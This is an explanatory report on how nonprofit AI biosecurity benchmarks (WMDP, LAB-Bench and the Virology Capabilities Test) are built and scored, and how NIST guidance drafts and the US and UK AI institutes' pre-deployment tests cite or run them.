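# Nonprofit Biosecurity Benchmarks in Government Guidance and International Reports

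## What are these benchmarks, and in what ways can a government use one?

Biosecurity benchmarks for artificial intelligence are fixed sets of biology questions or tasks, each with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. Most of them test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer technical questions. Some of that text concerns viruses, toxins and laboratory methods that are dual-use, meaning that both a vaccine researcher and a person planning an attack could need them. Governments want to know how much a model could help an attacker. Nonprofits have built several tests relevant to this question, and government guidance, government AI institutes and international reports have begun to refer to them.

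Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the biological-risk testing of eight AI companies and found that the companies reported three benchmarks most often. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public multiple-choice benchmark on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which a team led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in 2024. LAB-Bench is a set of biology research tasks that FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation, released the same year. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofit SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, came out in 2025.

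WMDP and VCT are hazardous-knowledge benchmarks. People treat a high score on them as a sign that a model has knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. LAB-Bench began as a measure of how useful a model is in research, but companies now also report parts of it in their biological-risk assessments.

### Why weapons risk is measured by proxy

Nobody can responsibly test directly whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons, because that would mean giving volunteers the model and seeing whether they produced a working weapon. Even a written exam on the real steps would be hazardous, because the questions and answer key together would amount to a manual. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, which are safer or cheaper substitute measurements. One kind of proxy, an uplift study, compares what people achieve with and without an AI model's help, usually on a harmless task that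 resembles the dangerous one. Uplift studies in real laboratories are expensive, and few companies could repeat one for every new model. A benchmark costs far less to run, and Ho and Berg point out that no other kind of evaluation allows easy numerical comparison over time and across companies.

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. The score means little without knowing how well random guessing and people would do on the same questions. Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing earns about 25 percent. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses randomly on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By that formula, a score of 60 percent corresponds to knowing about 47 percent of the answers. The formula is only a rough guide, since models can do better than random guessing by ruling out implausible options.

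SecureBio recommends running VCT in a format where the model must select every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. A list of five statements allows 32 possible selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 3 percent of the time. A score of 44 percent on VCT is therefore not directly comparable to a score of 82 percent on WMDP, and may be the more impressive result.

The human reference point, or human baseline, is the average score of people with stated qualifications working under stated conditions. Those conditions also differ from test to test.

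Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine separate facts into a working sequence of steps. What can be inferred from a score also depends on what the test asks for. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, has planned a working group on this question. Its project outline (NTI, 2026) suggests that evidence of troubleshooting ability may support a stronger inference about risk, if that ability lets someone complete a step that would otherwise defeat them. The group also plans to identify terms for which the field has no shared definition.

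### The executive order and WMDP

In the United States, official demand for such tests goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). In it, Biden defined "dual-use foundation models" as broadly capable AI models that could seriously endanger security or public health. The first danger listed in the definition, which the think tank Center for a New American Security reproduced soon afterwards (CNAS, 2023), is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological and similar weapons. Biden also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to begin work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, with a focus on those that could cause harm. President Donald Trump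 revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

Li and colleagues opened their paper by citing the order. They wrote that government institutions and the large AI companies were already developing tests for dangerous capabilities, but that these tests were private, so outside scientists could not use them to look for ways of making models safer. They also thought the tests were too narrow, because each examined a few specific routes to harm, often by hand, and a reassuring result would reveal little about other routes. They intended WMDP as a public alternative. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, listed governments first among the groups that had lacked a good dataset for assessing hazardous knowledge.

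The benchmark has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Because more than half concern cybersecurity, anyone citing a WMDP result as evidence about biology needs the score for the biology questions alone. The Center for AI Safety's announcement gives an older count, from launch, of 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them on biology.

The work cost more than $200,000. Most of the 23 institutions on the author list are universities. The others include SecureBio, Scale AI and several other companies, such as the defence contractor RTX BBN Technologies and the AI developer xAI. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They began with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attack might proceed and where an AI model might help. The biological threat model runs from the first idea, through repeated rounds of designing, building,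 testing and learning, to the release of an agent. The writers then wrote questions that an attacker might face at those stages, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three bands to keep WMDP from becoming a weapons manual. General biology, of the kind in any school textbook, is harmless. Instructions for making a weapon are too dangerous to publish. WMDP draws only on the band between these two, which is specialist knowledge such as expert-level virology. Its questions cover precursors to the dangerous knowledge, topics closely related to it, or single components of it. For example, published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses. On the release of pandemic pathogens, WMDP includes nothing beyond the historical record of bioweapons and bioterrorism.

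Experts then checked the questions for sensitive material, and the team dropped any question that an expert flagged. Two more specialists judged every biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export-control rules, which restrict the publication of some technical information.

The screening removed 122 questions from the biology part. Li and colleagues kept these as a private set to check whether the public questions work as a proxy for them. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on both sets and found similar accuracy on each, before and after altering the model to remove hazardous knowledge. This is useful evidence that the screening did not make the public test unrepresentative of the more sensitive questions, but it does not connect either set to what a person could do in a laboratory.

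That alteration of the model was WMDP's other purpose, and it shaped the contents. Companies mostly train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Li and colleagues wanted to delete the knowledge itself, a technique known as unlearning, and researchers had no public yardstick for whether a deletion had worked. Their own method, RMU, continues a model's training with a penalty in two parts:

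*L* = *L*(forget) + *α* · *L*(retain)

The "forget" part pushes the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, far off in a random direction when the model processes hazardous text. The "retain" part keeps the activations close to those of the original model on harmless text. The weight *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The method cut the biology score of Yi-34B, a mid-sized open model, from 75.3 to 30.7 percent, not far above guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.6 to 70.6 percent. But its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 57.2 to 22.3 percent, so it had lost ordinary virology knowledge along with the hazardous kind.

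Li and colleagues expected people to use WMDP's questions for unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model, so they concentrated on offensive knowledge that they would like models not to have. They mostly avoided defensive subjects such as biosafety, which nobody would want a model to forget. Researchers working on unlearning want a model's score to fall, while an official can use the same score to gauge danger. Li and colleagues intended both uses, except in chemistry, where they intended the questions only for measurement because they doubted that unlearning the subject would be worth the loss to a model's general abilities.

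Anyone can download the WMDP questions and code. Access to the scientific papers used as the biology "forget" material is more restricted. CAIS and SecureBio's request form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, requires applicants to name their institutions and collaborators and agree not to pass the collection on.

The original results give two reference points, 25 percent for guessing and 82.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 on the biology questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) puts the human expert baseline at 60 percent. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who is also the WMDP paper's senior author, wrote the article with Laura Hiscott. If the 60 percent figure holds for the biology questions, GPT-4 was already well above it when WMDP came out.

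### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, by contrast, built LAB-Bench to track progress towards its goal, "to automate scientific research" (Rodriques, 2024). In announcing the benchmark, Rodriques wrote that most science tests for AI measured knowledge, whereas LAB-Bench would measure whether a model could carry out researchers' everyday tasks.

LAB-Bench has 2,457 questions in eight categories, which cover finding information in papers, supplementary files and databases; reading figures and tables; working with DNA and protein sequences; and correcting laboratory protocols. In the protocol questions, the model has to identify what went wrong in a written procedure that contains a deliberate error. The hardest category is a set of 41 "cloning scenarios", multi-step problems in assembling DNA that Rodriques expected to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes each. Every question is multiple-choice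 because FutureHouse did not trust models to grade free answers automatically in most categories.

Rodriques thought that an AI system would have to match human performance across the benchmark to be a valuable scientific assistant, but that this would not be sufficient. The cloning scenarios were the only part for which he suggested that high accuracy might be enough. These claims are about usefulness to a scientist, not about weapons.

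FutureHouse's human evaluators could use any tools except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools, which put the models at a disadvantage on questions that call for a database search or sequence software. The cloning scenarios probably favored the models, because the problems were so laborious that the evaluators often did not think them worth their time. Rodriques warned that the human score on these scenarios might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists. In 2024 nearly every model trailed the human evaluators in every category. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have since passed the human score on the cloning scenarios, and repeats the warning about that score.

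FutureHouse published 80 percent of the questions and kept 20 percent private because of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the questions during training and so scores well from memory. FutureHouse can detect this by comparing a model's results on the public and private questions. WMDP also withheld questions, but because of what readers might learn from them.

FutureHouse developed its question-writing method in-house, with money from Open Philanthropy and from Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The successor benchmark, LABBench2, has more than 1,900 tasks, and most of the team behind it works at a company, Edison Scientific. Laurent and colleagues concede that the original benchmark made compromises to suit the models of its time, such as multiple-choice answers and somewhat unrealistic framing. They still describe it as "a de facto benchmark for AI scientific research capabilities",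 which is again a claim about research.

AI companies brought LAB-Bench into the weapons debate by reporting results from it as evidence on biological risk. Ho and Berg list the protocol, sequence, cloning and figure questions as the four parts that companies report this way. This use makes sense because a person working on a pathogen would need many of the same skills as any other biologist, but FutureHouse did not design the questions for it. OpenAI also wrote its own open-ended version of the protocol questions, so two published "LAB-Bench" results may come from different tests.

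### The Virology Capabilities Test

VCT is narrower than the others and more focused on practical lab work. Virology experiments often fail for reasons that no textbook lists, and a researcher who is stuck will typically show a colleague a picture of the cells and ask what to try next. SecureBio wanted to measure how well an AI model could do the colleague's job. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* gives two reasons for the project: such help could speed up work on vaccines and antivirals, and it could also make viruses easier to misuse.

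SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, many of them at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. They averaged almost six years of experience. By the close of submissions, 68 of them had contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question double-blind, so neither writer nor reviewer knew who the other was. SecureBio then had non-experts try the questions with a web search and discarded those they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

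Hendrycks and Hiscott give a different number of contributors in AI Frontiers, describing VCT as the joint work of 57 expert virologists. The two counts may come from different stages of the project.

VCT covers virology with dual-use potential, so it leaves out general methods of molecular and cell biology. SecureBio also excluded a small amount of virology that it judged excessively hazardous. The remaining material is standard technique that laboratories use every day for beneficial research, and SecureBio states that VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se". It measures skilled help, which would be equally useful for work on dangerous and harmless viruses.

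To set a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists sets of questions matched to their declared areas of expertise. The virologists could use the internet and averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3, the best model at publication, scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and outscored 94 percent of the virologists on their matched sets. The scoring helps explain the low expert average. Each correct answer records the consensus of a few virologists on how to solve a problem, and a partly wrong answer gets no credit. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than it had expected at finding the consensus of their own field, and that the leading models are surprisingly good at it. Another possible explanation is that some questions have more than one defensible answer. SecureBio itself saw a few cases in which AI models consistently gave answers that differed from the key, which led it to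 ask how progress can be measured once expert opinion is no longer a reliable standard.

*AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Chow's report for TIME, lists four institutions behind the study, none of them a company: SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio thus contributed to both of the hazardous-knowledge benchmarks that officials are most likely to encounter.

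SecureBio has published VCT's method and model scores, but it controls the questions in its evaluations more tightly. Under its published rules for model assessment, it keeps part of each evaluation entirely to itself, plants marker text that helps reveal leaks, and forbids companies to train models on any of its questions.

*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists three later benchmarks that SecureBio does not publish: the World Class Bio benchmark, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. SecureBio has also built tests in which an AI system must use software tools to carry out parts of a workflow instead of answering questions, and it licenses evaluations to several leading AI companies. Its researchers helped write a 2024 paper that criticised private testing, but SecureBio has practical reasons for returning to it. Public questions can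 leak into a model's training data, and detailed ones can instruct readers. Private testing still leaves outsiders with the difficulty that Li and colleagues described.

### Four levels of official use

A government can use a benchmark in four ways, each a stronger commitment than the one before. The examples below and the test in them, PathQuiz, are invented.

| Level | What happens | Invented example |
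|---|---|---|
| Cited as evidence | An official document reports a score in support of a statement about AI | "Leading models now score 80 percent on PathQuiz, up from 50 percent last year." |
| Named as an example of a method | Official guidance mentions the test as one way of doing something | "Developers can assess biological knowledge with a question set such as PathQuiz." |
| Run by a government body | Officials, or a contractor acting for them, give the test to a model | "The institute ran PathQuiz on the model two weeks before its release." |
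| Required by a rule | A binding rule obliges someone to use this particular test | "A provider must run PathQuiz on every new model and report the score." |

Use at one level does not imply use at the next. A risk report may include a PathQuiz score because no better number exists, without recommending the test to developers. Officials who name PathQuiz in guidance may never have run it. An institute that runs it may give it little weight beside a dozen other tests, and its choice to run the test does not oblige anyone else to do so. A test can also be used at a higher level without being used at the lower ones, since a legislature could require a test that no public body has ever tried.

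The top level is also the easiest to claim by mistake. A rule that obliges companies to "assess biological risk" requires them to test, but not to use any particular benchmark, even if they all choose the same one. For example, in Executive Order 14110, Biden called for benchmarks of harmful capabilities some months before WMDP, the earliest of the three, was published. Li and colleagues cited the order in support of their test, but the order could not have endorsed it.

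## What does US government guidance say about them?

The main US guidance on this kind of testing is NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that develop large AI models. The US AI Safety Institute, the unit of NIST that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, released a first draft in July 2024 and a much longer second draft in January 2025.

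NIST cited WMDP only in the first draft and LAB-Bench only in the second. Both benchmarks appear only in endnotes. VCT came out a few months after the second draft, so NIST could not have cited it.

In both drafts, NIST sets out seven objectives, from anticipating how people might misuse a model to disclosing what the developer did about it. Benchmarks come under the fourth, measuring the risk of misuse. NIST offers the practices under each objective as examples and accepts that developers may reach the objective in other ways, so developers are not required to use any benchmark.

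### WMDP in the first draft

In the first draft, NIST describes measuring a dangerous capability directly as the ideal. Where that is impractical, a developer can compare the new model with an existing one whose risks are known, or test it on a safe task that resembles the dangerous one. If the most accurate measurement would be expensive, the developer can first run a cheaper test, such as an automated evaluation on tasks that would be easier for the model than the capability of concern.

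The endnote to that example lists three works. One is Li and colleagues' WMDP paper. Another presents a set of hacking challenges from New York University, and the third is a report from the University of California, Berkeley, titled *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*. (In red teaming, experts play the attacker and try to misuse a model.)

The cheap test is meant as a screen. NIST suggested using such tests only as a sign that a model *lacks* dangerous capabilities. If the result is inconclusive or points to a possible risk, the developer should rely on more costly and precise measurements. Li and colleagues applied the same reasoning to WMDP scores, where a low score is reassuring but a high one does not prove danger.

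By July 2024, developers could no longer use this screen to clear the leading models on biology. GPT-4 had already done well on WMDP's biology questions when the benchmark came out, so the developer of a comparable model would have had to run the more expensive tests anyway. The screen was still useful for weaker models, whose developers are also less likely to afford a laboratory study.

NIST also warned that inexpensive benchmarks may suggest that a model has dangerous capabilities when more rigorous and realistic tests would not confirm this. One reason is that many attacks require physical infrastructure and a means of distribution as well as knowledge, and controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything a model can explain. NIST asked developers to keep test questions out of their training data and to measure any overlap, which is harder with a public test such as WMDP.

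On the four-level scale, the citation is a weak case of a test named as an example of a method. NIST cited WMDP, in small print, as one example of a first test that takes few resources. It did not report a WMDP score or suggest that developers prefer WMDP to other tests.

### LAB-Bench in the second draft

In the second draft, NIST kept the advice on cheap tests, slightly reworded, but removed the endnote, and with it the references to WMDP and the Berkeley report. It moved the hacking challenges to a new appendix on cybersecurity, as examples of a type of benchmark that it describes as widely used. NIST announced the draft in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which mentions feedback from more than 70 experts but gives no reason for dropping WMDP. The draft also adds unlearning, by name, as a suggested way to reduce a model's harmful knowledge.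 Unlearning is the WMDP paper's other purpose, but NIST cites other research to support the suggestion.

The two references to LAB-Bench are in new appendices. In Appendix C, NIST surveys the kinds of test a developer can use, from plain questions and answers to physical and simulated environments. Its example of a question-and-answer test is running a model on "MMLU, GPQA, and other widely used, public benchmarks". MMLU tests general knowledge, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Endnote 55 lists the LAB-Bench paper among the sources for that phrase. NIST thus presents LAB-Bench as a widely used public question-and-answer test, alongside two tests that are not specifically about weapons.

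The other reference, endnote 71, is in Appendix D, which applies the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse. NIST advises there that multiple-choice questions should have plausible wrong answers, so that a model cannot find the right one by elimination, and cites the LAB-Bench paper in support. A developer could follow this advice on writing questions without running LAB-Bench.

Appendix D also contains a passage where a reader might expect to find WMDP. NIST describes automated benchmarks for chemical and biological risk as standardised sets of questions on a broad range of dual-use topics, usually "hundreds if not thousands" of them. WMDP fits this description well, with 1,681 questions on biology and chemistry, but NIST names no example. It does make other recommendations about design that apply to the three benchmarks:

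- Open-ended questions resemble real use better than multiple-choice ones, and developers can check a multiple-choice test against a small open-ended version. WMDP and LAB-Bench are both multiple-choice, and VCT also has the model select from a list.
- Human experts should have the tools and web resources that they would normally use. FutureHouse and SecureBio both allowed this to a large extent when they set their baselines.
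- Developers can test models with the tools that experts use, such as sequence software. FutureHouse's original results for LAB-Bench came from models without tools, so by this standard they may understate what the models could do.
- Image analysis may matter for laboratory troubleshooting. More than two-thirds of VCT's questions include an image.

Both drafts carry the same disclaimer on the contents page. NIST says there that identifying any equipment, software or materials "does not imply recommendation or endorsement", or that they are the best available. The wording suits a laboratory paper that has to name the instruments used in an experiment, but it is broad enough to cover a benchmark. A company that cited these endnotes to describe LAB-Bench as "recommended by NIST" would contradict the document it cited.

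### How close the benchmarks are to real misuse

In Appendix C, NIST distinguishes five ways a test can relate to the misuse it is supposed to reveal. The first two columns below follow NIST's descriptions. NIST did not sort the three benchmarks, so the last column is an inference from their contents.

| Relation to misuse | What the test involves | Benchmarks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Essentially the task that an attacker would attempt | None |
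| Safe proxy | A harmless version that requires the same capabilities, such as making a safe virus with similar properties | None |
| Subtask | A single step of the longer misuse task | None, though VCT comes near |
| Similar capabilities | A different task that experts think requires similar skills | VCT; LAB-Bench's protocol, sequence and cloning questions |
| Simpler task | A task that experts are confident is much easier than the misuse | WMDP; LAB-Bench's questions on papers and figures |

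WMDP belongs with the simpler tasks, because picking the right answer from four options is much easier than carrying out the work the question is about. NIST cited WMDP in the first draft as an example of this kind of test. Li and colleagues derived the questions from the stages of an attack, but the questions are not subtasks, because answering a question about a step is not the same as completing it.

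The case for treating VCT as a subtask is stronger. NIST counts troubleshooting among the technical barriers holding attackers back, and lists "multimodal laboratory troubleshooting" among the tasks developers could measure. A VCT question about a failed experiment, with a picture of the cells, is close to that task. However, in NIST's biological example of a subtask, novices use the model to carry out difficult steps of a protocol. Nobody carries out a protocol in VCT, and SecureBio left out the virology it considered too hazardous. VCT therefore fits better as a test of highly similar capabilities.

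LAB-Bench is harder to classify because its parts differ. The protocol, sequence and cloning questions test skills that are also needed to work on a pathogen, whereas reading a figure is a more basic skill. FutureHouse designed the tasks for another purpose, so a developer who uses them as evidence of risk has to show separately that they resemble misuse. NIST suggests asking scientific and national security experts to judge the resemblance.

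The placement matters because each relation supports a different inference. NIST considers weak performance on a subtask a strong indication that a model will do badly on the whole task. A test of similar capabilities provides weaker evidence the less similar the tasks are, and when they are only distantly related, the results are usable only where a large error is acceptable. A model's failure on a simpler task can be reassuring, but its success reveals little.

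In Appendix D, NIST adds that simpler tasks often have "limited utility" for chemical and biological risk, because the leading models already match human experts on many of them. It makes exceptions, especially for designing new agents and testing designs by computer. Its evidence includes the pre-deployment tests of two models that it ran with its UK counterpart in late 2024. This judgement may explain why the second draft no longer includes WMDP, a simpler task on which models were already doing well. But NIST has not said so, and staff may simply have dropped the endnote when they rewrote the recommendation.

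NIST regards laboratory work that closely matches misuse as the most reliable evidence, but also as costly and potentially dangerous. When a developer cannot do this work, NIST suggests either testing the model on comparable tasks, preferably several, or comparing it with a model that has already been studied. Comparable tasks include safe proxies, subtasks and tests of similar capabilities.

### Proxy model comparison

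NIST calls this second alternative "proxy model comparison". A proxy model is a deployed model that resembles the new one and whose risks are better understood. The proxy here is another AI model, not a substitute test. The method has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a widely used model, A, that researchers have already tested in a laboratory uplift study.
2. The developer gives A and its own new model, B, the same questions on laboratory troubleshooting, under the same conditions.
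3. If B scores significantly lower than A, the developer may conclude that B's risk is manageable, without a laboratory study of its own.
4. If B scores about as high as A or higher, the comparison does not settle the matter, and the developer needs other evidence.

The third step requires a gap that is too large to be due to chance. On a test of 322 questions, the length of VCT, a score of around 40 percent has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Two models would need to differ by roughly 8 points before a developer could be confident, at the usual 95 percent level, that one is really better. (This treats the two results as independent. Since both models answer the same questions, a question-by-question comparison can often detect a smaller gap.)

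Whether a real gap in scores justifies the conclusion depends on what the laboratory study of A found. Write *s* for a model's score, *u* for the uplift it gives and *T* for the level of uplift that would be alarming. Suppose that the study found *u*(A) < *T*, so A gave little help. If uplift never falls as the score rises, then *s*(B) < *s*(A) implies

*u*(B) ≤ *u*(A) < *T*

and B is below the alarming level too. If the study found that A gave a lot of help, this argument fails. B would be no more helpful than A, but it could still be above *T*.

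Suppose A scores 45 percent on PathQuiz, the invented test, and B scores 30. If novices succeeded at a harmless laboratory task 12 percent of the time with A and 11 percent without it, B's lower score is reassuring. If they succeeded 40 percent of the time with A, B might raise the rate to 13 percent or to 35, and the developer cannot determine which from the PathQuiz scores.

NIST's own example is a less reassuring comparison. Researchers have found model A "to provide sufficient uplift for viral synthesis", and the developer of model B concludes that B's risk is manageable because B scored lower. NIST may have meant to write "insufficient". The example also makes sense as written if everyone already has access to A, because NIST asks developers to assess marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to what attackers can already do, and a weaker model would add little. But this reading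 assumes that attackers can use A as freely as B. If A's developer blocks dangerous requests and monitors its users, while anyone can download and modify B, B could add risk despite its lower score.

Both versions also assume that the question set ranks models in order of their practical usefulness to a novice. A developer could unintentionally change that ranking, for example by removing virology papers from B's training data. This might lower B's test score more than its usefulness, particularly if users can later train the missing knowledge back in. NIST recommends designing benchmarks around the capabilities that prove critical in laboratory studies, which would make the assumption safer, but it does not identify any benchmark built this way.

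The first draft was stricter about when a developer could rely on a proxy model's results. NIST wrote that the developer could do so if the two models were similar "across a broad range of evaluations", and asked it to record any meaningful differences between them. In the second draft's example, similarity on a single type of question is enough. NIST describes the method as especially valuable for organisations with limited resources, which are also the developers least likely to have evidence besides the score.

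A developer following the guidelines can therefore use results from a question set that NIST never names to decide whether to go on to more expensive testing. The example fits VCT best, since VCT consists of questions on laboratory troubleshooting, and LAB-Bench's protocol questions are the next closest match. NIST describes a type of test and leaves the choice to the developer, so this does not count as use at any of the four levels. A small developer will probably choose a test for which model A's score is already public, which favours benchmarks that are already popular.

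### What commenters asked for

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity research centre, made the clearest request for standard tests in its comment on the first draft of *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The centre wrote that there was no unified framework for what biosecurity evaluations should contain, and no shared view of how worrying a given capability level is. As a result, companies were testing for different risks on different assumptions. It considered the question whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" too vague to be useful.

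The centre wanted NIST to encourage "targeted, standardized evaluations" of two pandemic-level risks. One is that AI makes it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories. The other is that it helps people create new pathogens or variants that could start a pandemic. None of the three benchmarks tests for either risk separately. VCT comes closest because it focuses on virology, but it mostly tests standard laboratory technique.

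Johns Hopkins also urged NIST to cover biological AI models, which are trained on data such as protein sequences and can generate new ones. Question sets are of little use for evaluating these models because the output may be a sequence whose effects nobody can judge without making and testing it, which could itself be dangerous.

NIST added Appendix D after this round of comments. It gives developers a shared vocabulary for tests and advice on designing them, but no standard set of evaluations. Responding to the second draft in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins centre welcomed the appendix and supported using comparable tasks and proxy model comparison instead of closely matched laboratory work. It also wanted NIST to explicitly advise developers against closely matched tests that involve synthesising dangerous, transmissible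 agents. This is sensible on safety grounds, but it would make developers rely more on indirect evidence, including benchmark scores.

The centre also asked for tests of whether a general-purpose model can help people misuse specialised biological models, which non-experts find hard to use. A direct test would require the model, or a person it is advising, to use the specialised software, so a multiple-choice question cannot provide one.

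Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, were more concerned with what developers do with the results. In their comment on the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues recommended that developers validate their model evaluations and risk estimates. They also wanted NIST to allow decisions based on capability thresholds, which are points at which a model can do some specified thing and therefore needs certain safeguards. Risk thresholds instead limit the probability and severity of harm, which are very hard to estimate.

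That proposal would make tests more important, since a developer has to measure a capability to know whether its model has crossed the threshold. In the second draft, NIST dropped its advice to set a risk threshold for each type of threat and instead asked developers to match expected capabilities with suitable safeguards. It did not tie any safeguard to a benchmark score.

SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, argued for more modest guidance. It asked the institute to recognise the current limits of measuring misuse risk, and to label practices "aspirational" if they lack technical guidance on how to carry them out. The Johns Hopkins centre described much the same gap but wanted NIST to help fill it with standard evaluations, whereas SIIA wanted NIST to expect less of developers until the gap was filled.

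### The status of the draft

NIST released the second draft of the guidelines on January 15, 2025. Five days later, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the authorities for the guidelines. NIST still kept the comment period open until March 15. The draft also relied on the National AI Initiative Act, which the revocation did not affect.

The guidelines appear to have remained a draft for at least a year after that. In a March 2026 update to the 2024 article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, Werner still called them a draft guide and described the project as active as of August 2025.

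## Which tests do government AI institutes run, and who builds them?

In late 2024, while NIST was drafting these guidelines, its AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) jointly tested two models before their release. The US institute used LAB-Bench for the biology part of both tests, so LAB-Bench reached the third level of official use, which is use in a test run by a government body.

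### The joint tests of 2024

The first test was of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and results with the other. Only the US institute's biology findings are public. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that the UK institute was not publishing its own "at this time".

The US institute chose LAB-Bench partly because most public benchmarks test textbook knowledge and models were already at or near expert level on many of them. A slightly higher score on those benchmarks would have revealed little about risk. The institute did not mention WMDP, but the same objection applies to it, since Ho and Berg describe WMDP as testing hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way. LAB-Bench had practical tasks, and FutureHouse had already collected human scores for comparison.

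The institute ran five of the eight question sets in the public part of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, a total of 1,166 questions. It did not report using FutureHouse's private questions to check for contamination. It considered the sequence, cloning and protocol questions the most relevant to biological risk because they cover core laboratory skills for working with biological agents. Ho and Berg are less convinced by the protocol questions, since a real attacker could look up the correct version of a published protocol.

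The institute also changed FutureHouse's procedure. In FutureHouse's runs, only the people had tools, so the institute gave the models a programming environment with standard packages for handling DNA on the sequence and cloning questions. It also required the models to answer every question, whereas FutureHouse had let both people and models choose "insufficient information". To keep the comparison fair, it added to the human evaluators' scores what they would be expected to gain by guessing at random on the questions they had skipped. For example, someone who got 60 of 100 four-option questions right and skipped 20 would score 60 percent under the original method and 65 percent after the adjustment.

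The second test, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) used the same five question sets, and UK AISI again withheld its biology findings. The institutes published the LAB-Bench scores as bar charts and described in words how the models compared with the human experts:

| LAB-Bench questions | Number | Tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
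|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Yes | Slightly better | Weaker, but close |
| Cloning scenarios | 33 | Yes | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | No | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| Figures in papers | 181 | No | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| Tables in papers | 244 | No | Similar | Similar |

Without the tools, Claude scored significantly below the experts on everything except tables. The tools raised its score above the experts' on the sequence questions, one of the three sets that the institute thought most relevant to risk, but had no clear effect on its cloning results.

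The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted the prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, but the institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many tests. The difference between the two models on sequences may therefore be partly due to these problems.

For o1, the US institute added two experiments. In the first, it ran each cloning question 20 times and took the model's most frequent answer. This helps when a model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. With this method, o1 matched the human experts. But with only 33 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the 600 sequence questions. Because of this uncertainty and FutureHouse's own doubts about the human score, the result is weak evidence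 that o1 could do a molecular biologist's cloning work.

In the second experiment, the institute tested whether multiple-choice answers were helping the models. It took 200 sequence questions of five kinds, each with a single definite answer, and removed the options. Scores for o1 and most of the other models generally fell, except on a task of counting the fragments that an enzyme would cut from a piece of DNA, where several models did about as well without the options. Part of the fall came from strict marking. In one case, o1 received no credit for giving a length of 380 when the answer key had 379. With options to choose from, a model off by one can often pick the nearest number. A month later, NIST recommended a similar check in the second draft of its guidelines.

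Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology evaluation of o1. In their summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 was generally comparable to the best of the models they tested alongside it.

None of these tests measured knowledge of weapons. The US institute acknowledged in the Claude report that it had tested research skills rather than help with "unequivocally risky activities, such as biological weapons knowledge". In the o1 report, the institute was still uncertain what the model's abilities meant for real-world risk, because it lacked better question sets and data from laboratory uplift studies. It considered multiple-choice tests most informative when a model falls far short of experts, much as Li and colleagues had with WMDP.

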